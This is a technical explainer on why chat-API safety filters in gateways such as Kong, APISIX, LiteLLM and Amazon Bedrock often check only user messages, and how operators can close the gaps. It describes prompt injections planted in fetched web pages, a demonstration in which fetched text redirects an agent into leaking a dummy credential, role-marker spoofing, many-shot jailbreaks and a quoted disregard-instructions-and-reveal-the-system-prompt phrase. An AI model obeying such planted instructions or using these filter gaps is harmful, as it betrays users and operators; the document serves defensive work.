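# Safety filters that check only user messages: how role-based gaps arise in chat APIs and how to close them

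## Message roles and where a safety filter sits

A safety filter for a language model is a program outside the model that inspects text on its way in or out and can block or alter it. Vendors often call these programs guardrails. Most applications reach a model through a chat API, an interface that accepts a conversation and returns the next message. The conversation is a list of messages, each labelled with a message role: system, user, assistant (the model's side of the conversation) or tool. Some filters inspect only the user messages. The model receives the whole list, so messages with other roles reach it unchecked.

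### One request, from list to text

OpenAI's documentation of the message format for its gpt-oss models uses a short weather exchange that includes every role. The application first gives an instruction to use a friendly tone and describes a function, get_current_weather, that the model may call. OpenAI puts this instruction in a separate developer role, but most people know it as the system prompt, so "system message" here covers both. A user message then asks what the weather is like in San Francisco. The model has no weather data, so it produces a tool call, which is an assistant message that names the function and passes "San Francisco" as the location. The application runs the function and appends the tool result (sunny, 20 degrees) as a tool message. The model can then write the reply that the user sees.

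In the five steps of OpenAI's *Function calling*, the application sends a first request with the question and the tool definitions, receives a tool call, runs the code, sends a second request with the output, and receives the final answer. The second request normally repeats everything in the first, because chat APIs tend not to keep earlier requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes its API as stateless, with the client sending the full history each time. A filter that reads only user messages therefore reads the question about San Francisco twice and never reads the weather data.

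Software converts the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model reads it, because a chat model only continues such a sequence. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, each model comes with a template for this conversion. For the weather exchange, the resulting text begins with a marker that opens the system message, followed by the instruction and a closing marker. The user's question and the remaining messages, through the weather data, follow in the same way. The text ends with a marker that opens an assistant message, and the model starts writing there. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The markers differ between models, even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which come from the same base model.

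Tool definitions go into the text too. OpenAI injects them into the system message, so the model reads a function's description like any other sentence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the result as "a single continuous stream of tokens", in which only the markers separate instructions from questions, retrieved data and the model's own reasoning. The paper's experiments suggest that models often judge a passage's role by its style rather than by its marker.

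### Who can write under each label

The application sets each message's role, so the role is only a claim about the message's provenance (who actually wrote it). The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which lays out how OpenAI's models should behave, defines the role as the source of the message, but developers may send "assistant" messages that the model never generated. How much a message's role can differ from its provenance depends on the writer's position in the system.

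An end user typing into an application controls only the wording of the user message. The application writes the system message, stores the assistant's earlier replies and adds the tool results. OpenAI also treats the user role as a catch-all for data the model should have, so the application may put a database record under that role alongside the user's words. The user can also type text resembling the chat template's role markers to try to make one message look like several. A host can counter this by stripping role markers from the input before passing it on.

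A client that holds an API key has much more control because it supplies the whole message list. It can write the system message, the question, an assistant reply that no model ever gave and a tool result from a function that never ran. Anthropic openly allows what it calls synthetic assistant messages. An API cannot simply reject assistant messages from clients, because any application that restores a saved conversation has to send the old replies back. The client controls almost everything except what the provider adds, such as system messages that OpenAI may insert and the developer never sees. An ordinary design mistake gives end users nearly the same control. If a web page assembles the list in the browser and the server forwards it unchanged, anyone who can edit the page's traffic can fill in any role.

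An outside party has neither a key nor access to the application, but can write a web page, email or file that a tool later fetches into the conversation. Ye and colleagues give the example of a web page with a hidden command addressed to any agent that reads it. When a model treats text from such an untrusted source as an instruction, the attack is called a prompt injection. The Model Spec gives tool messages no authority by default, so a model that follows it should ignore the command. But this rule governs the model's behaviour and doesn't add a filter to check the web page before the model reads it.

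### Checks along the path

The first place for a check is the application's own code, where it has easy access to what the user typed. It also has access to the history and tool results if the developer runs it after the application puts the message list together, rather than before.

Many organisations route their requests through a gateway, a proxy server between their applications and the model providers. A gateway is a sensible place for a rule shared by several applications, since it receives the full body of every request that passes through it. It can also change that body. For example, Langdock's API accepts a role named "agent" and renames it "assistant" before forwarding the request to Anthropic's models. Anyone writing a filter that selects messages by role name needs to know whether it runs before or after the renaming.

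Also, a gateway can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic's message threads, a beta feature, can store the conversation on Anthropic's servers, so that later requests carry only the new messages. Similarly, one of OpenAI's code samples refers to the earlier response by an identifier and sends only the tool result. In both cases, the model receives history that is absent from the current request. The gateway may have inspected that history when it was first sent, unless the earlier request took another route.

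The provider has the fullest view because only it sees the system messages it inserts and the hidden reasoning that some of OpenAI's models produce. Developers may receive that reasoning only in summary, if at all. The provider can check the input before the model runs and the output afterwards. When a request to Claude ends in a refusal, Anthropic returns a distinct stop reason and the policy category involved, which the application can log or act on.

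An output filter inspects what the model produces, and it can run at the provider, at the gateway or in the application. *Legilimens* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates input from output moderation and notes that either can judge its own text alone or the prompt and response together. In an application with tools, the output includes tool calls, which the application may execute without anyone reading them first.

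Refusal training belongs to a different category from all of these. Wu and colleagues distinguish alignment, which trains the model to reject unsafe prompts, from content moderation, which puts filters around the model. Refusal training can apply to every message because the model reads them all, but the model's response depends on the role label. According to Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, post-training teaches a model to treat system text as authoritative and never exposes it to harmful system prompts, while teaching it to expect harmful requests in user and tool text. The model has therefore presumably had less practice refusing a request in the system message than the same request in a user message.

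Refusal training is a poor reason to leave the filter incomplete. OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec and that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk. There is also some direct evidence that the two kinds of defence work better together. Ackerman and Panickssery attacked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with prompts containing dozens of invented exchanges in which the assistant misbehaves. Stripping the standard role markers forced the attacker to use made-up ones and weakened the attack. Fine-tuning the model on such attacks weakened it further, and the combination worked best overall. The study covers only one model and one family of attacks, but the result is what one would expect.

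### The coverage gap

It is now possible to define what a partial filter leaves out. Let *M* be everything the model reads or produces in an exchange, and let *F* be everything the filter inspects. The coverage gap is the set difference

*G* = *M* ∖ *F*,

that is, whatever is in *M* and missing from *F*. In the weather exchange *M* has six members: the system message, the tool definition, the user message, the tool call, the tool result and the final reply. A filter that reads only user messages has an *F* with one member, which leaves five in the gap.

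Suppose the operator bans the word "marmalade" and a filter always detects it in the text it receives. The table shows what each of three filters does when the word appears in each position.

| Where "marmalade" stands | Who may have put it there | Filter on user messages | Filter on the whole request | Filter on request and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message | The application, or a client with a key | Misses | Catches | Catches |
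| Tool definition | The application, or a client with a key | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| User message | The end user, or a client with a key | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| Tool call | The model, or a client that invents the history | Misses | Catches late | Catches |
| Tool result | An outside party, or a client with a key | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Final reply | The model | Misses | Misses | Catches |

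"Catches late" means that a filter that looks only at requests sees the tool call after the application has already run the function. The model produces the call in its first response, and the call becomes part of a request only when the application sends the second one. The delay is harmless for a weather lookup, but if the function sends an email, the filter finds the word after the email has gone out. The final reply has a milder version of this problem because it enters a request only if the conversation continues, and the user has read it by then.

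The five missed positions are not equally serious, as the second column shows. In a closed application where only the operator writes the system message, leaving that message out of *F* adds little risk. Leaving out tool results adds considerable risk once a tool reads the open web. If a company hands out API keys, the client can write to every position in the request. Text that the filter misses may still do no damage, because the model can refuse. A coverage gap therefore shows that one layer of defence is missing at a certain position, but not that an attack there will succeed.

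The table assumes that each kind of content has its own role, but this depends on the API. In OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, a tool result is a message with the role "tool". In the newer Responses interface, it is an item of type function_call_output with no role, so a filter that selects by role has nothing to match. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the client returns the tool result as a separate content block inside a user message. A user-only filter will catch "marmalade" there if it reads every block, but will miss it if it reads only text blocks. Anthropic puts the opening system prompt and the tool definitions in their own fields outside the message list, so even a filter that checks every message will miss them.

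An operator can therefore widen the gap without changing the filter. For example, GPT-6 Astra requires the Responses interface for tool calling, and a filter written for Chat Completions may stop checking tool results once the operator migrates. In the weather conversation, the model would still receive the same messages (*M*), but the filter would check fewer of them (*F*).

When several filters run, their *F*s combine only if the filters enforce the same rule. If a gateway checks user messages for "marmalade" and a provider checks messages in every role for weapons instructions, "marmalade" still goes unchecked in every role except user.

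### Role-play is a different problem

In writing about language models, "role" can also mean a persona. In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to adopt a persona in the hope that it will say what the model would otherwise decline to say. Wu and colleagues class this as "pretending", which changes the background of the conversation but keeps the same intention. A harmless version would ask the model to speak as a jam-maker with strong views on oranges, so that marmalade comes up without the user typing the word. The request for a persona is part of a message still labeled "user", so a user-only filter checks all of it.

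When a disguised request gets past the filter, the filter has checked the text but failed to recognize the request. This includes requests encoded in Base64, a simple encoding that many models can read but many filters can't. An operator can distinguish this recognition problem from a coverage gap by placing the plain banned word under each role label in turn. If the filter blocks the word in the user message but passes it in the tool result, it has a coverage gap. If it blocks the plain word under every role but still passes the disguised request, it has a recognition problem, which checking more roles won't fix.

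## Gateway filters that read only the user's latest message

Kong and Apache APISIX are general-purpose gateways that can also forward requests to language models. Each has a plugin called AI Prompt Guard, which checks requests against lists of regular expressions (patterns that describe text) before they reach the model. By default, neither plugin checks system, assistant or tool messages, and the APISIX plugin checks at most one message in an ordinary chat request. While an agent works through a series of tool calls, the APISIX plugin usually checks no messages at all.

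### Allow and deny patterns

An operator can give the plugin patterns to allow, patterns to deny, or both. Kong's *Allow and deny* uses both to keep an IT help desk on topic. The plugin accepts requests with phrases such as "what is", "how do I" or "install", and rejects requests with words such as "malware", "phish" or "dating". The deny list takes precedence, so the plugin rejects "what is malware" with an HTTP 400 error even though the request contains an allowed phrase.

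Apache APISIX's *ai-prompt-guard* describes the reverse order, in which the plugin checks allowed patterns before denied ones. Both orders accept the same requests, those that match an allowed pattern (if the operator has set any) and no denied pattern, and differ only in the error message.

### The scope settings

Two settings, both off by default, determine which messages the APISIX plugin compares with the patterns. Turning on match_all_roles extends the check from user messages to messages of every role, and match_all_conversation_history extends it from the last message to the whole list.

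Apache APISIX demonstrates the effect with a rule against US phone numbers. The plugin rejects a request with a phone number in the latest user message, but allows it if the number is in the system message or an earlier user message. With both settings on, the plugin rejects all three requests.

Kong released its plugin in February 2024, with version 3.6, and at first it could check only messages with the user role. Version 3.8.0.0, released on 11 September 2024, added a setting for checking other roles, match_all_roles, which is off by default. The same release fixed a bug in the conversation history setting that made the plugin check the first user message when it was supposed to check only the latest. A user could open with a harmless question, and later messages could reach the model unchecked. Kong's *Changelog* attributes both changes to pull request 13183.

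Kong describes its history setting, `allow_all_conversation_history`, in two incompatible ways. According to the parameter list, the plugin ignores all earlier prompts when the setting is true. The default is false, so by this description the plugin checks every user message unless the operator narrows it. According to the changelog, the plugin selects a single message when the setting is false. The parameter list is more likely to be right, because it fits the name if "allow" means letting old messages through unchecked, and because Kong's overview also presents the narrow check as optional. An operator can find out by putting a banned marker word in an earlier user message and seeing whether Kong blocks the request.

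### Position first, then role

With both settings off, the APISIX plugin reads only the last message in the list, and only if its role is user. In an ordinary chat, where the user always writes last, this gives the same result as picking out the user messages and reading the latest one. When the list ends with a tool result, however, the plugin reads nothing, while a filter that selected by role first would still read the latest user message.

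According to *AI Prompt Guard Configuration* from API7, which sells a commercial gateway based on APISIX, the plugin selects the final message first and then checks its role. It "does not search backward for an earlier user message". API7's overview of the same plugin, *AI Prompt Guard*, describes the default check less precisely as covering "the latest user content", which a reader could easily take to mean that the plugin first finds the user messages and then selects the last one.

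The plugin's automated tests are consistent with the stricter description in the cases they cover. In one Apache APISIX test, a route with default settings accepts a system message containing "badword", and in the next test the same route rejects a user message containing it. Another test sends three system messages with "badword" in the middle one. The plugin accepts the request when match_all_roles is on and the history setting is off, because it reads only the third message, but rejects it when both are on. Every conversation in the test file uses a single role, so no test covers a user message followed by a tool result. The evidence for that case is API7's description.

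The "badword" test also shows how the plugin handles a request with no user message. The route's allow list has one entry, "goodword", which the system message doesn't contain. A strict allow list would reject the request, but the plugin accepts it because there is no user message to compare with the list. An allow list meant to restrict a service to approved topics therefore has no effect whenever the plugin selects no messages to check.

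The table applies API7's description to two conversations. The first has a system message, a user message, an assistant message with a tool call, a tool result and a second user message. The second is the same conversation, but ends at the tool result.

| match_all_roles | match_all_conversation_history | System, user, assistant, tool, user | System, user, assistant, tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 1 of 5 (the second user message) | 0 of 4 |
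| On | Off | 1 of 5 (the second user message) | 1 of 4 (the tool result) |
| Off | On | 2 of 5 (both user messages) | 1 of 4 (the user message) |
| On | On | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

An operator who wants every message checked needs both settings, because turning on match_all_roles alone can still leave some messages unchecked. In the longer conversation, it changes nothing because the final message already has the user role. In the shorter one, it adds the tool result, but only because there is just one. If the model asks for the weather in three cities at once, the application appends three tool results and the plugin reads only the third.

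Even the bottom row doesn't cover everything the model reads or produces. Tool definitions are in a separate field of the request, and the model's reply comes afterwards. In OpenAI's Chat Completions format, the name and arguments of a tool call are also outside the message's content field, so "5 of 5" may include an assistant message whose only real text the filter didn't read.

### Why agent requests end with a tool result

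An agent is an application in which the model keeps calling tools until it finishes a task. The user writes nothing between the calls, so each new request ends with a tool message.

Suppose a user asks a question that takes three successive tool calls to answer. The application sends four requests. The first ends with the user's question, and the other three end with tool results. Under its default settings, the APISIX plugin reads one message in the first request and nothing in the rest. A task with *n* successive tool calls produces *n* + 1 requests, and the plugin reads nothing in *n* of them. If a coding agent makes 20 successive calls, the plugin reads nothing in 20 of the 21 requests.

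Unchecked tool results are a bigger problem than the user's question, which the plugin already read in the first request and which later requests only repeat. A tool result is never a user message, so under the default settings the plugin doesn't check it in the request where it first appears or in any later one. Web pages and emails, where an outside party can plant a prompt injection, enter the conversation as tool results.

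Clients other than agents can also send such lists. A client that supplies the whole conversation chooses the role of its last message, and if it chooses `tool`, the default check skips the user's words as well.

Kong's plugin behaves differently here. Kong describes its narrow check as scanning the trailing user message, which implies that the plugin filters by role before picking the last message. It would then find the user's question in the shorter conversation and read one message out of four, which helps if the question has never been checked. In a normal agent loop, though, the plugin reads the same question in all four requests and never reads a tool result.

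### The same settings in other request formats

The table assumes the Chat Completions format, in which each tool result is a separate message with the tool role. The APISIX plugin recognises several other formats, and the settings mean something slightly different in each.

In Anthropic's format, a tool result is a block inside a user message. An agent's request therefore ends with a message that passes the role test, so the shorter conversation no longer skips the filter entirely. The plugin may still not read the tool-result block inside that message, so operators should test this.

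API7 writes that the history setting does not apply to OpenAI's Responses interface. By default, the plugin checks the user content in the input field. With match_all_roles on, it also checks the instructions field and any input with another role. Tool results in this interface have no role, so they may go unchecked even with that setting on. Kong had a related problem. According to Kong's *AI Semantic Response Guard*, its guardrail plugins failed to extract the prompt from OpenAI requests that used input_text, a content type in the Responses format. Kong fixed this in version 3.16.0.0, in September 2026.

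The APISIX plugin treats a request as Anthropic's format only if the URL ends in /v1/messages. If an operator publishes the same interface at a different URL, the plugin treats the request as Chat Completions because it contains a list of messages, and checks only that list. By these rules, the plugin would not check Anthropic's top-level system prompt, even with both settings on.

If a request matches none of the formats that the plugin can inspect, the plugin by default lets it through unchecked and without a warning. The operator can change the fail_mode setting to log a warning or reject the request instead. API7 adds that none of these outcomes means the check succeeded. The plugin does reject any request body above 64 megabytes. Kong's parameter list gives a much lower default limit of 8,192 bytes for the body that its plugin may inspect. A long conversation easily exceeds that, so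 it is worth testing how Kong handles one.

### How a wider check changes the patterns

Turning on both settings closes most of the gap, but it also changes how the patterns work, because the plugin joins the selected messages into one text before checking it. A longer text makes a deny list stricter, since a banned word anywhere in it is enough to reject the request. It also makes an allow list looser, because API7 specifies that the text must match at least one allowed pattern, so an approved phrase in any message satisfies the list for the whole conversation.

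Kong's help desk would show both effects if its system prompt read "You help staff install software. Refuse questions about malware." If the operator turns on match_all_roles and scans the history, the word "malware" in the prompt matches the deny list, and Kong rejects every request. If the operator deletes the prompt's second sentence, the phrase "install software" matches the allow list, and the user can ask about anything that isn't on the deny list. An allow list works best on the latest user message and a deny list on the whole request, but one pair of scope settings governs both lists, so the operator needs a separate check for each.

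Patterns anchored to the beginning or end of a text can also break. One of APISIX's tests uses a deny pattern that must match the entire text. It works on a single message but would generally fail once the plugin joins several messages. Kong's guardrail plugins used to add a blank line at the end of the joined text, so patterns anchored to the end never matched. Kong fixed this in version 2.3.0 of its AI Gateway and warned that some patterns written to work around the fault would stop working. A deny pattern that expects the blank line, for example, now lets through text that it used to block. Operators should therefore retest their patterns after widening the filter's scope and after upgrades.

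### Narrower checks as an option

In other projects, the operator has to choose the narrow check. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, can pass text to an outside filter such as Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. According to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, the gateway sends Bedrock the entire message history by default, but an experimental setting reduces this to the most recent user message. The setting also narrows the check on images and other attachments. It doesn't run the optional scans of tool calls and tool descriptions, so if a guardrail combines it with those scans, LiteLLM gives an error at startup and doesn't load the guardrail. LiteLLM has said it may make the narrow mode the default, depending on user feedback.

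LiteLLM's *Guardrails* describes two more settings, which exclude system messages or tool results from the check but still send them to the model. On Anthropic's interface, the system setting applies only to the top-level system prompt. LiteLLM still scans system entries inside the message list because the client supplied them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends such entries in the middle of a conversation. Some describe the computer it is running on, and others contain corrections the user typed while a tool was running.

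LiteLLM suggests the experimental setting to operators who don't want these entries sent to Bedrock. With that setting on, a correction the user typed goes unchecked because it is labeled system, so the filter misses the latest user text it is meant to check.

A filter that reads only the latest user message also needs a rule for requests that contain no user message. A 2026 CodSpeed performance report covers a proposed change to LiteLLM's experimental setting that, according to its title, would make the gateway skip the input check in this case. The code branch's name includes the word "fallback", which suggests that LiteLLM previously sent something else to Bedrock for such requests. Skipping the check is consistent with the setting's stated purpose. It also lets the request through, as in the APISIX test with the lone system message.

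Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, can also send text to Bedrock Guardrails. Its *BedrockGuardrailConfig* includes an option, off by default, to evaluate only the latest user message. To find that message, the toolkit searches for the last user message that contains text or an image, so that tool results at the end of the list don't hide what the user wrote. For the shorter conversation in the table, Strands would read the user's question, whereas APISIX reads nothing. Strands would still leave out the tool result, which is the only new text from outside in that request.

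The AI module for the content management system Drupal has the same limitation, though there it wasn't a documented choice. In the issue report *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, abhisekmazumdar explains that two plugins receive the full conversation but evaluate only its final message. One compares text with regular expressions, and the other restricts the conversation to certain topics. In the report's example, a user asks something the guardrail would normally catch, then sends a harmless follow-up, and the plugin accepts the second request.

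The guardrail should have caught the first question when it arrived, but there is still a gap if the application keeps a blocked question in the history or if the question entered the history without a check. There is also a gap if the two messages are harmless separately but break the rule together. The report proposes either a new plugin that scans every user message or an option to do so in the existing plugins. Either would fix the example, but neither would check system, assistant or tool messages.

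The gateway in Tangle's *Guardrails* scans requests for personal data and prompt injections. Tangle states that the injection check covers only user messages and excludes system and assistant messages. Its patterns look for text telling the model to disregard its instructions or reveal its system prompt. They are suited to detecting direct attacks by a user, but not injections that arrive in tool results. By default, the gateway only reports what it finds, and an operator has to configure a policy before it blocks anything.

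### Why makers narrow the check

The best reason to scan only the user's latest message is probably that the operator's own system prompt can cause false blocks. A system prompt often lists things to refuse, so it can look like an attack. LiteLLM ran into this problem when version 1.103.0 began scanning the top-level system prompt on Anthropic's interface. Claude Desktop and Cowork, two of Anthropic's applications, send a long system prompt with every request. LiteLLM warns that a strict filter for prompt attacks can block these requests even when the user's message is harmless. The user can't fix this, and the operator may not be able to either if another company wrote the prompt.

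If a filter scans the whole history and the application keeps a rejected message in the conversation, the filter will also reject every later request that contains it, and the user has to start again. A filter that reads only the latest message lets the conversation continue, but the rejected message then reaches the model as part of the history, only one turn late. The better solution in both cases is to remove or replace the message after blocking it. Strands has a setting for this and recommends saving redactions immediately when the content is sensitive.

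LiteLLM and Strands also mention cost, and LiteLLM mentions latency. Both send text to a paid service, and a stateless chat API repeats the old messages in every request, so checking the full conversation means paying for the same text repeatedly. Cost is a weaker reason for Kong and APISIX, whose prompt guards run regular expressions inside the gateway and make no outside call.

LiteLLM has another option that avoids most of the repeated scanning without ignoring the history. When a piece of text passes the check, the gateway stores its hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text is edited. On the next turn, it sends Bedrock only the text whose hash it hasn't stored for that session. For example, if the first request contains a system prompt and a question, Bedrock scans both, and when the second request repeats them and adds a reply and a follow-up, Bedrock scans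 only the additions. If a client alters an old message or invents one, the hash is new, so Bedrock scans that message too.

By default the hashes last for 24 hours, and a request without a session identifier gets a full scan. LiteLLM recommends the full scan for policies that depend on checking new text together with earlier messages. The hashing option won't prevent false blocks from a system prompt, because the prompt has to pass once before the gateway can skip it. As a way to save money, however, the option seems clearly better than scanning only the latest user message.

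### When a narrow check is enough

These reasons hold only if the server, rather than the client, controls the messages that the filter skips. If a web application writes its own system prompt, stores the conversation and accepts only the user's next message from the browser, the filter reads each user message once, when it is the latest. Over the whole conversation, it therefore covers everything the user wrote, provided that every request passes through the filter and the application drops blocked messages from its history.

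The argument fails when clients hold API keys and send the whole message list themselves. An earlier message in that list may never have been the latest in any request, so the filter may never have checked it. Apache APISIX's phone number example needs only one request, with the number in the second-to-last message. The same applies to old assistant replies, which the client can invent. Gateways are especially exposed because they often serve many applications, and the list looks the same whether a careful server or a stranger with a key assembled it.

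LiteLLM treats system entries in the message list as client input but lets operators exempt the top-level system prompt from filtering. A client with a key can write both. Claude Desktop, for example, runs on the user's computer and sends its top-level system prompt to the gateway from there. The field a text appears in is therefore no better evidence of who wrote it than its role label. Skipping the system prompt is safe if the only callers are servers the operator controls and those servers don't insert text from users or outside documents into the prompt.

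LiteLLM is more cautious in another of its Bedrock modes, in which the operator lists the checks directly in the gateway's configuration. In this mode, LiteLLM treats all input as user content so that a system label can't exempt an injection from the check. Callers also can't weaken the checks.

Server control doesn't make tool results safe to skip, because an outside party may have written what the function fetches. An operator can reasonably skip results that contain only the company's own data, such as a stock count or an opening time. A setting that skips all tool results, like LiteLLM's, doesn't make this distinction, and it also covers any tool the agent may gain long after someone turned the setting on.

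An operator whose gateway serves both its own web server and outside developers can set a different scanning scope for each. The paid version of LiteLLM can assign guardrails to individual API keys, so the web server's key could use a guardrail that skips the system prompt, while outside developers' keys use one that scans the full request.

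## Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and tool content

Bedrock Guardrails is the filter that Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers alongside the language models on its Bedrock platform. LiteLLM can send text to it, or an application can attach a guardrail directly to its model request. With direct attachment, AWS determines which parts of the request the guardrail reads and excludes everything that passes between the model and its tools.

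### What an attached guardrail reads

Converse is Bedrock's chat API. To use a guardrail with it, an operator first chooses the filters, which can look for harmful content, prompt attacks, denied topics, banned words or personal data. The application then names the guardrail in each Converse request. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, all of these filters read the same fields:

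| Content | Does the guardrail evaluate it? |
|---|---|
| Input prompts, system prompts and the text of the model's response | Yes |
| Tool results | No |
| Tool definitions (description and input schema) | No |
| Arguments of the tool calls that the model generates | No |

The table comes from the documentation for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, as of 8 November 2026. AWS warns that features may vary by region, so operators elsewhere should test each row with a banned marker word such as "marmalade".

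In Converse, as in Anthropic's format, a tool result is a block inside a user message. The guardrail skips it because its block type is toolResult, so extending the check to more roles would not cover it.

According to the table, the guardrail checks the content of a tool result only if the model repeats it in its reply. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* suggests broader coverage. It says that guardrails "cover what the model sees", which would include tool results. It also warns that outside content can influence an agent before the model's guardrail has a chance to evaluate it, which suggests that the guardrail evaluates it later.

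### Marking text with guardContent

An application can mark text for checking by putting it in a guardContent block. The default for unmarked text differs between system prompts and messages:

- In the system prompt, the guardrail reads only marked text. If the application marks nothing, the guardrail ignores the whole system prompt.
- In the messages, the guardrail reads all ordinary text if the application marks nothing. A single mark in any message restricts the check to marked text in all of them.

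The two rules are independent, so marking the system prompt doesn't narrow the check on messages. The table's "yes" for system prompts applies only to marked ones, so an operator who attaches a guardrail and changes nothing else leaves the system prompt unchecked.

AWS suggests marking only the latest message in a conversation, which gives the guardrail the same narrow scope as the gateway plugins. It also suggests excluding context that the application adds. In one example, the application marks a request for a heavy metal playlist but not the instruction "Only answer with a list of songs." The guardrail can return a trace, a record of what it checked and found. AWS's sample trace lists 39 of 72 characters as guarded, which matches the 39-character request and the 33-character instruction. Operators can use this count to look for gaps in their own requests, but AWS doesn't specify whether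 the total includes tool results.

AWS contradicts itself on whether a guardrail always ignores unmarked text in messages. AWS states in one note that the guardrail skips this text entirely, but in a later example, a word filter for "background" catches the word in an unmarked sentence. A different rule may apply there because the marks in that example are for contextual grounding, a check on whether a source text supports the model's answer. Until a test shows otherwise, it is safer to assume that the guardrail skips unmarked text.

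Marking can't close the gap for tool results because an application can't wrap a toolResult block in a mark. A mark can contain only text or an image, according to AWS's *GuardrailConverseContentBlock*.

The application also needs to control which content is marked. If it forwards a client's message blocks unchanged, the client can mark one harmless sentence and exclude every other message from the check.

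### One agent request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent when the city museum opens on Sunday. The agent has a tool for fetching web pages and an attached guardrail that bans the word "marmalade". The application does not mark any content with guardContent.

| Step | New content | Does the guardrail read it? |
|---|---|---|
| The application sends the first request | The system prompt | No, because it is unmarked |
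| | The definition of the fetch tool | No |
| | The user's question | Yes |
| The model produces a tool call | The web address in the arguments | No |
| The application fetches the page and sends the second request | The text of the museum's page | No |
| The model answers | The opening time | Yes |

Now suppose someone has added a line to the museum's page asking any AI system that reads it to mention marmalade. The guardrail doesn't flag the second request because it rechecks only the user's question. The model may ignore the added line. If it does mention marmalade, the guardrail detects the word and blocks the answer.

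Checking the answer gives less protection against other instructions. If the instruction is to give the wrong opening time, the answer contains no banned word and nothing a content filter would flag as harmful. If the instruction is to use another tool, the model responds with a tool call, and the guardrail doesn't check the call's arguments either. The application may then run the function before the model writes any text for the guardrail to check.

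Matsuzaki demonstrates this in *Securing AI agents* with an agent on Bedrock. A user asks for a harmless summary, but the text the agent fetches contains an instruction to use a second tool. The agent follows it and includes the tool's output, a dummy credential, in its answer. A separate guardrail check detects the credential, but Matsuzaki had turned off blocking to see how the attack would unfold. The demonstration shows that fetched text can redirect an agent, but not how often this happens or how well a guardrail with blocking turned on would prevent it.

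Datadog, which sells its own filter, published the article on its blog. In the same scenario, that filter classified the user's request as safe and the fetched text as an injection. Each check took about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds, and the six checks together took over 10 seconds, so checking every step can noticeably slow an agent down.

### Checking tool content in a separate call

Bedrock's ApplyGuardrail API checks text without calling a model, so an application can use it for the fields that Converse skips. AWS's article on tool interactions shows how to do this for an agent built with Strands. The example code checks the user's message before the agent starts, the arguments before a function runs, and the result before it goes back to the model. The code cancels the tool call if the guardrail flags an argument, and replaces a flagged result with a short notice.

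For the museum agent, these checks would cover both the web address and the page. However, AWS's sample code has gaps that developers will inherit if they copy it. The check on user input reads only the latest user message. The check on arguments reads only top-level strings, so it misses text inside a list or a nested object. The check on results reads only text blocks, so it misses structured data in other block types. None of the three reads tool definitions, which an application could check when it loads them and again whenever they change.

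A more serious problem is that the sample code submits tool results as OUTPUT. ApplyGuardrail requires a source, either INPUT or OUTPUT, and the guardrail applies different policies to each. According to Redpanda's documentation on configuring Bedrock guardrails, prompt-attack detection evaluates only input. If so, the sample code checks the museum's page for harmful content and personal data but not for prompt injections, which are the main reason to check it. Submitting the page as INPUT should fix this. An operator with separate rules for output can submit it both ways, which requires a second call.

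MuleSoft, which also connects to Bedrock's guardrails, puts the limit for a synchronous ApplyGuardrail call at about 25,000 characters. The application has to split longer pages, preferably into overlapping pieces so that no instruction is cut in two.

### Scores from InvokeGuardrailChecks

On 16 June 2026, AWS added another way to check text between steps, an API called InvokeGuardrailChecks. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) explains that one agent request can involve dozens of steps with different risks. An application can choose the checks for each call without creating a guardrail first. The API returns scores but never blocks anything, so the application has to decide what score is too high and act on it.

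An InvokeGuardrailChecks request looks like a Converse conversation, with roles and content blocks, but it has no place for a toolResult block. The API accepts only text blocks and only the system, user and assistant roles. Some guard models (language models trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe) also lack a tool role. To check a tool result with the API, the application has to extract the text and assign it one of the three roles. AWS's *Concepts* suggests that applications can pass on an existing conversation "with little or no reshaping", which is too optimistic for agents. AWS doesn't recommend a role for tool results, but the user role seems the best choice because they already arrive in user messages in Converse.

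The choice of checks also affects what Guardrails detects. Jinno (2026), in *[Update] InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!*, tested a sentence telling the model to disregard its instructions and reveal its system prompt. The sentence scored 1.0 for jailbreak and for prompt leakage, but 0.0 for prompt injection, on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator who checked web pages only for prompt injection would miss it, so requesting all three checks makes sense. Jinno gave every test message the user role, so the results don't show whether the role affects the score.

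A message's language can affect its score. In Jinno's tests, an insult that scored 0.6 in English scored 0.2 in Japanese. A threshold based on English messages might therefore let the Japanese version through.

InvokeGuardrailChecks also covers less than a full guardrail. It can check for harmful content, prompt attacks and personal data, but it doesn't support denied topics or banned words, so an operator can't test it with a banned word like "marmalade". An invented email address would work instead, since the addresses in Jinno's tests scored 1.0.

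### Policies at AgentCore Gateway

With either API, a developer has to add the check everywhere the agent's code needs it. AWS's AgentCore Gateway, which sits between agents and the tools, models and other agents they call, can run checks outside that code. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced on 17 June that guardrails can evaluate the input of every call to a gateway target and the output of every authorized action. For the museum agent, that would include the web address and the returned page if the fetch tool is behind the gateway. The gateway would still not check calls to functions that run inside the agent's own process.

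Operators write the rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. A guardrail rule names an action, a check, a score threshold and the path to the field the gateway should check. Jinno (2026) tested several rules in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*. A "forbid" rule on the prompt field blocked a violent message before it reached an agent, and another on the messages field did the same for a request to a model. A "suppressOutput" rule withheld an agent's reply because it contained an email address, though such rules can delay or block streamed replies. Jinno lists tools as a third kind of target but didn't test a rule on one, so the evidence for tool results is AWS's announcement.

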